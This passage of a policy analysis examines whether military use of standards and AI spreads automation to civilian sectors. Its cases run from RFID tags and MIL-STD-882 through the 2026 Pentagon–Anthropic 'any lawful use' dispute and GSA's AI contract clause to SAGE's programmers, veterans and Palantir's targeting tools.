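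The suppliers had to pay for the tags, while most of the savings went to Walmart and the Pentagon. A company that shipped ten million cases a year would have spent $2 million on tags at 20 cents each, and it still needed barcodes for its other customers. Metal and liquids interfered with the signal, which was a serious problem for suppliers of products such as canned soup. The industry had also started with incompatible tags and agreed on a common type only in December 2004, a few weeks before the deadline.

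Many suppliers did the minimum. They stuck radio tags on goods bound for Walmart or the Pentagon just before loading the truck and changed nothing else in their warehouses, a practice the trade called "slap and ship". Walmart later scaled back its plans. Radio tags eventually spread widely in clothing shops, where a tag on every garment lets staff count sizes and colours quickly. By then the tags were much cheaper, and the retailers who paid for them also got the savings.

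Walmart had the same trouble with the same technology, so the Pentagon's requirement fell short for reasons other than its military origin. Even together, two huge customers could not make suppliers reorganise their warehouses for someone else's benefit.

### What the successes had in common

| Standard | Could anyone build to it? | Did civilian users gain enough to adopt it themselves? | Main alternative |
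|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Yes, after McLean gave up his royalties | Yes | Conventional cargo ships, which needed far more labour |
| TCP/IP | Yes | Yes | OSI, which had few products |
| GPS | Yes | Yes, with a free signal | Russia's GLONASS, which was short of working satellites in the late 1990s |
| Ada | Yes, but good compilers came late | Mainly in safety-critical work | C and C++ |
| Radio tags on cases | Yes, from the end of 2004 | Suppliers rarely did | Barcodes |

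An open specification may be necessary, but it isn't enough, because Ada and the radio tags had one too. The successful standards also had rivals. OSI had the support of most European governments and eventually the Pentagon, but customers could not easily buy it. The outcome depended on whether a rival already worked well enough at a reasonable price, as C and barcodes did.

The successes differ from the failures most clearly in their benefit to civilians. But that benefit is easy to see afterwards and hard to judge in advance, and five well-known cases are too few to prove a rule. "Without subsidy" also needs qualifying, because American taxpayers still pay for the GPS satellites and the Pentagon paid for early TCP/IP software. Civilians chose these standards freely, but partly because the US government had covered the initial cost.

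### Standards that carry caution

Military standards can also make civilian industry more careful. In 1959 the Pentagon issued MIL-Q-9858, which required contractors to run a documented quality programme instead of relying on inspectors to catch bad parts at the end. NATO and the British defence ministry developed similar requirements. Britain published a civilian version in 1979, which became the main basis for the international ISO 9000 standards of 1987. Factories worldwide now use these standards. In the 1990s the Pentagon cancelled its own standard and accepted the civilian one.

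Another military standard, MIL-STD-882, deals directly with how much control a system gives its software. The Pentagon first issued it in 1969 to make engineers look for hazards before accidents happened. Engineers rate each hazard by its likelihood and the harm it could do. American railway regulations list an edition of the standard among the acceptable ways to check the safety of computerised signalling.

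The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by its degree of control. When an error could kill someone and the software only gives information to an operator who makes the decision, engineers must analyse the software's requirements and architecture and test its safety in depth. If the software acts by itself and nobody can step in, they must also analyse the detailed design and the code. A hospital that applied the same rule to an infusion pump would have to do more analysis before letting the pump set doses than before letting it suggest them to a nurse.

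A civilian sector that copied the standard would find delegation more expensive, which is the opposite of what the claim about military AI predicts. But the method fits AI models imperfectly. Engineers can read the code of a conventional program to see what it will do, but a language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can check line by line. A safety standard also does little to spread caution if the military stops applying it. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive standards of this kind unless a statute requires them.

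### Military specifications for AI

The Pentagon mostly buys AI models that civilians already use, and many of its technical requirements also come from civilian sources. Even the 110 security requirements in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency.

Security rules for AI itself are probably the standards most likely to spread. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to write them into contracts. The requirements must cover risks such as stolen models and tampered training data, and the Pentagon may build on existing schemes such as CMMC. Banks and hospitals worry about the same risks, and an AI company that has protected its models for the Pentagon has little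 reason to protect them less for other customers. Such rules would make AI safer to use, but they could also remove one of cautious organisations' main reasons for keeping AI away from important work.

Secure hosting is less likely to become a general standard. The Pentagon grades its published requirements for cloud services by the sensitivity of the data. At the level for sensitive unclassified work, which GenAI.mil uses, suppliers generally have to keep government data apart from that of private customers. This means running a separate service, so the supplier has to pay the cost F in the formula anyway. A bank may benefit from what the supplier's engineers learned, but it does not need the same arrangement and can choose among commercial security certifications instead.

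The military is following civilian practice in data formats. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to enforce its 2021 directive on data, which requires its offices to use interfaces based on industry-standard technology that no single company owns. This makes it easier to connect AI to military records, but the technology was already available to civilians.

A military standard could do the most good in testing, because buyers everywhere have trouble judging whether an AI system is reliable enough to act alone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing before use, but it does not set a test that a hospital or bank could adopt. Large cuts to the Pentagon's testing office in 2025 make the Pentagon less likely to develop one soon.

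Rules for agent identity would have the most direct effect on delegation. When an AI agent places an order or requests a file, the receiving computer must be able to identify whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do. Civilians have done much of the public work on this. NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software, and handed it over to a foundation backed by several technology companies in December 2025. A separate military standard would have to compete with one that many products already use, much as Ada competed with C.

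The Pentagon could still speed up the adoption of a civilian standard by requiring it. If it told its suppliers to accept orders from its AI agents and to pass the requirement on to their own suppliers, a valve manufacturer would have to build the connection once. The manufacturer could then offer the connection to civilian customers at almost no extra cost. At present, a clerk may read each order and notice that somebody has asked for 1,000 valves instead of 10. The clerk's job could disappear, along with that check for errors, just as ARPANET users stopped copying files through relay machines once all the computers followed the same rules.

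## AI contract terms, from the Pentagon to civilian agencies

Changes in contract terms are easier to trace than changes in habits because contracts are written and dated. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI suppliers should allow every lawful use of their models. By March a civilian agency had published draft contract terms with nearly the same wording.

The limits at stake came from AI companies' own usage policies, which customers accept when they buy access to a model. Some of these policies restrict what customers can delegate to the model. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for instance, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, medicine and essential government services. A benefits agency bound by those rules could not let the model stop payments without human review, even if no law required that review. Such a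 policy limits automation in civilian sectors, but the company that wrote it can change it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

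The ban on autonomous warfare limits delegation directly by keeping a person in the decision to kill. The ban on mass surveillance limits what the government does, whether people or software make the decisions. In practice, though, surveillance on that scale depends on delegation, because no agency could hire enough people to read everyone's messages, but it could use software to read them.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September.

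The restrictions also cover defence contractors, but only in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A company that makes both military radars and hospital scanners can still use Claude for the scanners. But it might find it simpler to use one model for everything, and it would then stop using Claude for the scanners too.

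### Two court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The appeals court split two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, whether the department itself or its contractors used the model.

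Under the ruling, suppliers can still restrict how customers use their models, but they now know that the Pentagon may exclude them after a dispute over those restrictions, and that a court may let the exclusion stand. CCIA, a trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review. The ruling left one of the two legal grounds for the Pentagon's exclusion intact.

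### The civilian draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. Within days of Hegseth's determination, it published a draft clause for AI purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms.

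Suppose a benefits agency wanted a model to decide which payments to stop, and the supplier's policy required a person to review such decisions. Under the draft, the agency could have ignored the policy, and the supplier could not have withdrawn the licence in response. The supplier would probably also have had to switch off any filter that enforced the policy. But the draft did not require retraining, so a model that had learned to decline certain tasks could presumably have kept declining them, unless the agency argued that the training was itself a discretionary policy.

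*GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, concludes that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies. It also describes how the draft would have made companies that use another firm's model responsible for the model maker's compliance, even if they use the model under a click-through agreement they cannot negotiate. A ten-person firm selling a claims-sorting tool, for example, would have had to promise the government compliance that only the model's maker could deliver.

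Other parts of the draft would have helped people check the software, though they would not have required agencies to have an official do so. Suppliers would have had to give agencies a way for people to oversee the system and intervene, summarise the steps between a request and an answer, and link to the sources the system had used. They would also have had to report within seven days any change that materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use.

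Two less prominent provisions affected how much the licence would have mattered. An agency and its supplier could agree to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order, so a company with a model in high demand might have negotiated its restrictions back in. The provision on "eyes off" data handling allowed the supplier's staff to look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. That is a sensible protection for people who claim benefits, but it would have weakened the supplier's restrictions by making it hard to notice that an agency was breaking its usage policy.

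### How the clause changed

GSA gave the public until 20 March to comment on the clause. After companies asked for more time, it extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed adding the clause to its main set of contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agency published a revised draft on 17 June, and its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 3 August.

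The June revision dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. Under the new wording, an agency could use a model only for the purposes and work defined in its contract or order, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The licence also covered only commercially available features. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in its comments.

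GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The main objections Will (2026) describes in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* were commercial. The software company Palantir did not want to be held responsible for models it did not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia worried about companies that publish models for anyone to download. The draft could have imposed obligations these companies had no way to meet, even though they may never see any government data.

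The dispute was largely about liability, ownership and cost, and neither company's main complaint was that officials might let software make their decisions. The suppliers' usage limits seem to have benefited from the dispute anyway. Industry might do less to defend civilian limits if removing them did suppliers no harm.

GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that contracting officers may use such a change immediately and must use it from its effective date, which was 19 October for the AI clause. The change stays in force until GSA cancels it or writes it into the regulations.

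| Subject | March draft | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes defined in the contract or order (June) |
| Conflict with the supplier's own terms | The clause wins | The clause wins (October) |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Forbidden, but with no duty to retrain the model | Not mentioned in Crowell's or Will's accounts |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Suppliers must maximise use of American-run models (June) |
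| Political neutrality | A list of "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity (October) |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier deals with performance problems | At any time (October) |

The phrase closest to the Pentagon's demand was therefore gone by June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not list a return of the phrase among the October changes. It is less clear what became of the rule against refusals. If a version survived, agencies would still have a strong argument against any filter a supplier had added as a matter of policy.

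The October version kept the rule that the clause overrides the supplier's terms. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another alert from Wiley, reports that the rule covers conflicting company policies and terms of service, including those a customer accepts by clicking. The rule has less effect when the licence is narrow. An agency that bought a model to summarise letters could not cite the clause to justify using the model to decide claims.

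But if the contract lists deciding claims as a purpose, the supplier may no longer be able to rely on its general usage policy. It would have to object before signing. A large AI company can afford to turn down the contract or negotiate, while a small firm that depends on government work may not question the stated purposes much.

Civil-liberties groups had mostly fought the rules on political neutrality and were relieved to see them shrink. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the result a significant improvement, but thinks the vague duty to be accurate and objective leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can now suspend them whenever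 it wants. An official who could not use the licence to make a supplier drop a restriction might still have other ways to apply pressure.

### Who should decide what is allowed

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the politicians who run the armed forces and the benefits agencies, but not the managers of an AI company. Legislatures can ban uses they dislike, and courts can review what officials do. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose which missions an air force flies, and a supplier that can forbid a use might do so after the army has built its planning around the product. Similarly, if a legislature has authorised an automated fraud check, it seems odd for a software company to be able to veto it.

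Critics can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not written the law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves officials to decide how much human judgement is appropriate. American agencies have also bought location data from brokers, though they might have needed a warrant to demand the same data from a phone company. In areas like these, a supplier's terms may be one of the few rules in force. Removing them would leave the decision with the officials who want to use the software, because the legislature has not made one.

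The government has the stronger argument about who should have the final say. A private company's view of autonomous weapons should not override a law on the subject. But companies need not sell their products for every legal purpose, and a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another. The Pentagon's designation went further than changing suppliers, because it also restricted what contractors could use. The department's best justification is that a contractor's software may feed directly into military systems, so a restriction it has declined to accept from Anthropic could still affect it through another company's product.

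Supplier limits are also fragile. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security work before the dispute began, and the Pentagon had other companies to turn to when Anthropic would not loosen them further. If only one supplier adopts a restriction, that supplier can lose a contract without changing what the customer eventually does. This is a good reason to put the most important limits into law, but not to strip them from contracts before any law exists.

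### Copying or a common source

The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the civilian clause copied the military one. Hegseth asked for the language in January, the dispute peaked at the end of February, and GSA's draft appeared in early March. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft alongside the dispute and notes that all federal agencies had recently received orders to stop using Anthropic's technology.

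However, GSA may have started work earlier. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), which Wiley published in June, GSA dates the initial draft to January. The text that became public in March has "FEB 2026" in its heading. Other lawyers, including Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, refer to a March draft.

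If a January draft already contained the licence for any lawful purpose, the ultimatum to Anthropic cannot have caused it, although Hegseth's January order still might have. If GSA added the licence at the end of February, it looks much more like a response to the dispute. Comparing the January and March texts would do much to settle this.

White House policy could also have produced both terms. According to Wiley's March alert, GSA wrote the clause under a memo in which the president's budget office told agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. The March draft cites White House documents for its definitions of American AI and of a large language model, and for the impact assessments that agencies must carry out, but the paragraph containing the licence and the rule on refusals cites none. White House policy therefore explains why GSA was writing an AI clause, but does not clearly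 explain the disputed wording.

The order to every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology is further evidence of a common source. The Pentagon has no authority over civilian departments, so the order had to come from higher up. The most likely explanation is that the administration wanted similar terms everywhere, and GSA used the Pentagon's wording because it was already available. This inference is based on timing and phrasing, and a single email between the two agencies could disprove it.

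On this account, the military's exemption from civilian rules contributed little to the civilian contract terms, since officials who want fewer supplier restrictions in both sectors can pursue them with or without the exemption. The Pentagon may still have made the civilian terms easier to propose, because "any lawful use" sounds less radical once a large department has adopted it. But that effect is far too weak to support the claim that military use of AI pulls civilian sectors toward automation.

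The exclusion of Anthropic did not extend to civilian agencies as completely as the early order suggested. In September, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its classified networks, GSA was still offering it to civilian agencies for $1 per user. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the offer would run until 31 October.

### What a right to any lawful use would change

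A licence permits a use without requiring it. Removing a supplier's restriction leads to more delegation only if an agency wants to delegate, the law allows it, and the restriction was the thing preventing it.

Suppose 100 government offices use a model to help sort benefit claims, and ten of them want to stop reading the files. If the law requires an official to read the files in six of those ten, the supplier's policy can affect at most four. If two of those four were already ignoring the policy, which an "eyes off" rule would make easy, the new licence would lead only two more offices to stop reading the files.

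The numbers are invented, but the effect could grow as models improve and staff budgets shrink, because more offices might want to stop reading files and each would face one fewer obstacle. A simple count also omits that a supplier's refusal forces someone in the agency to notice that the planned use is controversial, and perhaps to ask a lawyer or a minister about it. With a general licence, a junior manager could make the change by editing a setting.

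The rule against refusals would probably have had more effect than the licence, because few officials read a usage policy before they type a request, but everybody notices when the software refuses one. If a model won't recommend cutting off a claimant unless a human has reviewed the case, the official has to do the review or find another tool. Without the refusal, the official can get the recommendation without a review. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the March draft would have left the model's capability unchanged but removed one of the supplier's ways to limit its autonomy.

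Some of GSA's terms have the opposite effect. The October version lets the government suspend a model at any time, even without a performance problem, and suppliers must still report changes that materially weaken guardrails. These terms make it easier for an agency to return a decision to people when software goes wrong, but only if the agency watches for problems and still has staff who know how to do the work.

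### Terms for private customers

There is no clear sign that the Pentagon's demand or the GSA clause led AI companies to loosen their terms for banks and hospitals. Such a change would have been the strongest evidence from this episode that military use of AI pulls civilian sectors toward automation.

AI companies have little reason to use the same contract terms for every customer, because a second set takes only a lawyer's time and perhaps a few software changes. Anthropic had different terms for national-security customers before the dispute started. A hospital that buys Claude on standard terms gets those terms regardless of what the Pentagon has signed.

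GSA's October version also leaves most private business unaffected. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, it does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, so a consulting firm that uses a model to draft its own invoices does not need to change its agreement with the model's maker. Suppliers need to pass the requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

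The more plausible route is through the product. A supplier that builds a version without certain filters for a large government customer has already paid for the engineering, and a bank could then ask for the same version. The June wording made this less likely for civilian agencies, which could use only features already for sale. Military contracts have no publicly known restriction of this kind, and the Pentagon already has some specially tuned models.

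A supplier could still refuse a bank's request to drop human review, and it would have to consider its own liability if an automated loan refusal turned out to be illegal. It might agree if a competitor offered looser terms. The clearest evidence that looser terms were spreading from government to civilian use would be a company that gave up human review in a government contract, then removed the same requirement from its public usage policy and cited the government's experience as the reason.

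## Trained people and shared contractors

Working habits are harder to copy from a document than contract terms, but they can spread from the military to civilian sectors when people change jobs. A supplier with both military and civilian customers can also sell both a product designed around the same way of working. Copying a contract would not necessarily have the same effect, since a hospital could sign the same contract as the Pentagon and still have doctors make every diagnosis.

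### The boomerang effect

In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Coyne and Hall propose that military methods come home through a "boomerang effect". A government that fights abroad, or prepares to, can try out ways of controlling people that its laws and voters would not allow at home. Some of these methods then return through four channels. War concentrates power in the central government. The people who run interventions learn new skills and come to see harsh methods as normal. They later take jobs in domestic agencies and companies, and change how those organisations work. Finally, equipment that made control cheaper abroad also makes it cheaper at home.

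Their clearest example is Ralph Van Deman, an American army officer who helped build a large system of files on Filipinos after the United States occupied the Philippines in 1898. The files covered people's appearance, finances, relatives and politics. Van Deman came home in 1902, but his expertise had little effect there until the First World War created demand for it. The army had shown little interest, and despite years of lobbying he got his own intelligence division only in May 1917, a month after the United States entered the war. The division then worked with a league of private citizens who carried out about three million "investigations" of suspected radicals and German sympathisers.

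Police SWAT teams followed a similar path. After the Watts riots of 1965, John Nelson, a Los Angeles police officer who had served in a Marine reconnaissance unit in Vietnam, proposed small squads with special weapons. Daryl Gates, a senior officer, championed the idea, and the city had its first team in 1967. The criminologist Peter Kraska estimated that American SWAT deployments rose from about 3,000 a year in 1980 to 45,000 in the early 2000s. The teams' work also changed. *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime but may harm police reputation* (Mummolo, 2018) found that about 90% of deployments in Maryland over five years were to serve search warrants.

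Coyne and Hall attach conditions to the theory. Brutal and visible methods are hard to bring home. King Leopold's agents mutilated people in the Congo, for example, but he could not have ruled Belgium that way. Judges and voters who want a limited state can also block a method if they can see it. A government brings methods home more easily when it believes the enemy is already inside the country. Coyne and Hall add that domestic crises can expand state power without a foreign war, and that a country can reverse the changes, though this is usually very difficult.

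These conditions make the theory more believable but also harder to test. If the effect can take decades, and some interventions have no effect, almost any history fits the theory. The SWAT example also has domestic causes, since Los Angeles had just had a major riot and the war on drugs later led police to carry out many more forced-entry raids.

The theory is also about governments controlling people, whether or not a machine makes the decisions. For example, Van Deman's clerks kept their files by hand. But the point about visibility applies well to AI, because voters notice an armoured vehicle in their street, while few would notice if an official stopped reading the files behind a ranked list.

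### Armoury mechanics

Skilled workers have also carried military methods into ordinary factories. In the early nineteenth century, a gunsmith filed each part of a musket until it fitted its neighbours, so a part from one musket rarely fitted another. The US government wanted guns that soldiers could repair with spare parts. In 1813 it ordered 20,000 pistols from Simeon North, a Connecticut gunmaker, on the condition that their parts be interchangeable. Over the following decades, national armouries and private contractors worked out how to do this with special-purpose machines, fixtures that held the metal in the same position every time, and gauges, which were hard metal templates for checking parts. A part passed if it fitted the gauge, so nobody had to judge it by eye.

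In *From the American System to Mass Production*, David Hounshell (1984) follows the mechanics who took these methods elsewhere. The sewing-machine company Wheeler & Wilson hired several of them in the 1850s, including William Perry, who had worked at Samuel Colt's gun factory. The company made 799 machines in 1853 and about 174,000 in 1872. The methods then spread to bicycles. In 1878 Albert Pope ordered his first 50 from the Weed Sewing Machine Company, which worked in a former rifle factory in Hartford. By the mid-1890s American companies were making over a million bicycles a year.

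In this case, the mechanics brought civilian companies a way of working along with the tools. They taught the companies to rely on gauges and fixtures for decisions that a skilled fitter used to make. As with numerical control, though, a person had made those decisions in advance.

However, civilian companies could do well without the military method. Singer's workers filed parts to fit for decades, yet the company outsold Wheeler & Wilson in 1872, with about 220,000 machines. It moved toward armoury methods gradually, as its output grew too large for hand fitting. In Chicago, the Western Wheel Works became one of the largest bicycle makers by stamping parts from sheet steel, a technique that didn't come from the armouries. The mechanics made the military method available to companies earlier than it would otherwise have been, but companies adopted it when it suited their business.

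### Programmers from SAGE

The American air-defence system SAGE trained many more people in much less time. From the late 1950s, its computers combined reports from many radars into one picture of the sky and helped officers direct fighters toward intruders. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a non-profit that grew out of the RAND Corporation, wrote most of the software.

According to *The System Builders* (Baum 1981), a history of SDC, only about 1,200 people were programming the early machines when the company's predecessor at RAND began recruiting programmer trainees in 1955. Recruiters toured the country looking for people with logical minds and some mathematics or science, and gave them psychological tests. Trainees took an eight-week course on the SAGE computer and, from 1957, another eight weeks on the SAGE programs. SDC hired about 7,000 people across all jobs in five years.

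Half of SDC's programmer trainees left within four years, and 70% left within seven. The Air Force limited their salaries, and SDC's managers chose not to match outside offers because they saw the company partly as a university for programmers. By 1963, SDC had 4,300 employees and 6,000 former employees.

The 6,000 people who left SDC included psychologists, clerks and others who had never written a program. In the first half of 1959, about five in eight of SDC's new employees took professional jobs. If the same share held for those who left, about 3,750 of them were professionals, including some of the psychologists. SDC veterans liked to say they had trained "this country's first three thousand programmers". The number is plausible, but "first" is not, since 1,200 people were programming before them.

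Some of these people stayed in military work. An SDC manager said trainees left because companies such as Northrop and Litton, both defence contractors, would double their pay. The number of former employees is therefore an upper limit on how many took their skills into civilian industry.

SAGE also reached civilians through IBM, which supplied its hardware. According to IBM, the project brought in 80% of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and its technology led to Sabre, an airline reservation system. Sabre's full name, Semi-Automatic Business Research Environment, echoed that of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

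Sabre arguably delegated more than SAGE did. In SAGE, an officer called the weapons director ordered fighters into the air, while in Sabre a clerk typed in a request and the computer checked for a free seat and recorded the sale without anyone's approval. American Airlines could accept this because a mistake would anger a passenger rather than start a war. The airline had also used electromechanical machines to track seats since the 1940s, so it hardly needed the Air Force to suggest automation. The military project supplied people and technology, but the airline decided how much to leave to the computer.

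### What veterans take to civilian jobs

Unlike SDC's programmers, most people who leave the armed forces do not have a rare skill that companies badly want. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the evidence at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *The Defense Economy and American Prosperity* (2015). He concluded that someone who joins the military at 18 and leaves ten years later will probably have slightly lower skills and wages than a similar person who spent those years in a civilian job.

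Bernanke relied partly on a study by the economist Joshua Angrist. Comparing veterans directly with other people is misleading because those who join the military differ from those who don't. Angrist instead used the Vietnam draft lottery, in which the government drew birth dates at random to decide whom to draft first. He compared men whose dates came up early with men whose dates came up late, and estimated that white veterans were still earning about 15% less than similar non-veterans in the early 1980s, though the gap later closed.

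Bernanke warned that Vietnam draftees may differ from today's volunteers, and that training in electronics may be worth more to an employer than training in combat. According to InsideSources, Phil Carter of the Center for a New American Security replied that recent veterans need time to readjust before any benefit appears. Later research partly supports Carter. *Army Service in the All-Volunteer Era* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the Army's cut-offs on its entrance test. Black recruits were earning $5,500 to $15,000 a year more 11 to 19 years after applying, while white recruits' earnings did not change significantly.

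Bernanke's general conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for volunteers. But wages measure what employers will pay for, and a veteran could bring a habit to a new job without earning more for it. *Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2015) provides better evidence on habits. It found that large American companies run by veterans invested less, were less likely to commit fraud, and did better when their industry was in trouble. Cautious people may be more likely to join the military, so service may not have caused the difference. Still, these results don't suggest that veterans push companies into risky new methods. Nearly all of these executives served long before modern AI, so people who served in an "AI-first" force could behave differently.

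### How many people leave with experience of AI agents

About 200,000 people leave active duty in the US armed forces each year. Nobody publishes how many of them used AI agents daily, but figures for GenAI.mil allow a rough estimate. If half a million of the Pentagon's three million people use generative AI nearly every day, and the people who leave are typical, about 33,000 near-daily users leave each year.

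Most of those people use chatbots, not agents. In the spring of 2026, staff started about 180,000 agent sessions a week. If each regular user started one session every working day, there would be 36,000 regular users, or 1.2% of the workforce. About 2,400 of them would leave active duty in a year. Use has probably grown since, but even with ten times as many users, only about 24,000 would leave in a year.

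Civilians are learning the same tools in far larger numbers. Gallup found in late 2025 that about 10% of American employees used AI at work every day. With roughly 160 million people in work, that is 16 million daily users, nearly 500 times the 33,000 people who leave the forces with similar experience each year. Ten years of such departures would equal only about 2% of today's civilian users. If just 1% of civilian workers used agents daily, that would be 1.6 million people. Everyone leaving active duty in a year would equal one-eighth of that number, even if they all used agents.

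SAGE was different because hardly any civilians could program when it began, so a company that wanted programmers in 1960 had good reason to hire from SDC. In 2026, a bank can hire staff who have worked with AI agents from another bank.

The averages could miss the effect of a few influential people. Nelson and Gates were able to start the first SWAT team without large numbers of veterans because Gates had the rank to get it approved. The closest equivalent today may be the GenAI.mil Task Force, led by two captains, which places technical experts inside military units to help them build AI into their work. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes its work with units including the 82nd Airborne Division, and reports that the Pentagon has made use of the GenAI.mil portal mandatory. Someone who has reorganised a division's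 paperwork around AI could sell the same service to a hospital chain, and could affect more civilian jobs as a consultant than thousands of veterans who only used the portal.

Even at this level, people also move in the opposite direction. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. The Army wanted them to teach it how technology companies work.

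### Palantir

Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system, may be a stronger link between the military and civilians than any group of veterans. It began in 2003 with software that helped intelligence analysts search many separate databases at once, and the CIA's investment arm was an early backer. The US government is still a huge customer, but in the third quarter of 2026 American companies paid Palantir more than the government did for the first time. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) gives the American figures. The foreign figures in this table are the worldwide totals minus the American figures. The worldwide totals come from 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results.

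| Customers | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | $984 million | 43% |
| US government | $953 million | 41% |
| Foreign governments | $192 million | 8% |
| Foreign companies | $184 million | 8% |

Palantir's sales to American companies were 148% higher than a year earlier, and its sales to the US government were 96% higher. These two categories do not correspond to civilian and military use. Government revenue includes sales to civilian bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Fortune (2025) lists among Palantir's customers along with the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Commercial revenue probably includes sales to some defence contractors, since Palantir quoted one, L3Harris, as a satisfied customer when it presented these results.

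If military use of AI pulls civilian sectors toward automation, Palantir's products should have appeared in the armed forces first and reached civilians later. Its oldest product, Gotham, roughly followed that path. Palantir built Gotham for intelligence and military analysts, and the Los Angeles police began using it in 2009. Europol, the EU border agency Frontex and German state police forces now use it, according to *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) by CFG, a European think tank.

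The order of military and civilian use is less clear for Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, and NATO bought a version in 2025. The Los Angeles police had already been ranking people for several years by 2017, so they did not get the idea from Maven. Under a programme called LASER, a person got five points for being on parole or probation, five for gang membership, and one for every recent contact with the police. Analysts used Palantir's software to help prepare bulletins on the people with the highest scores, and officers went looking for them. Any new contact with the police then added to a person's score. The scoring rules were simple enough to work out on paper, and the department dropped the programme in 2019 after its inspector general found that officers had applied the rules inconsistently.

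Immigration enforcement looks more like targeting. Palantir has supplied ICE with case-management software since 2014. In 2025 it won a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help the agency decide whom to prioritise for deportation and track who has left the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows ICE officers possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be right.

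The similarity between the military's Maven and ICE's ELITE is the best evidence in Palantir's history that a way of delegating decisions to software spread to a civilian agency. In both systems, software searches far more records than people could read and proposes targets, and people decide which ones to act on. An officer who sees only the people on the map has left part of the decision to the software. But the similarity does not prove that ELITE's design came from Maven. The US government wanted a large increase in deportations, which gave ICE a reason to automate the search regardless of what the military was doing. Evidence that Palantir had reused Maven's ranking methods or approval screens for ICE would make the case for a connection much stronger.

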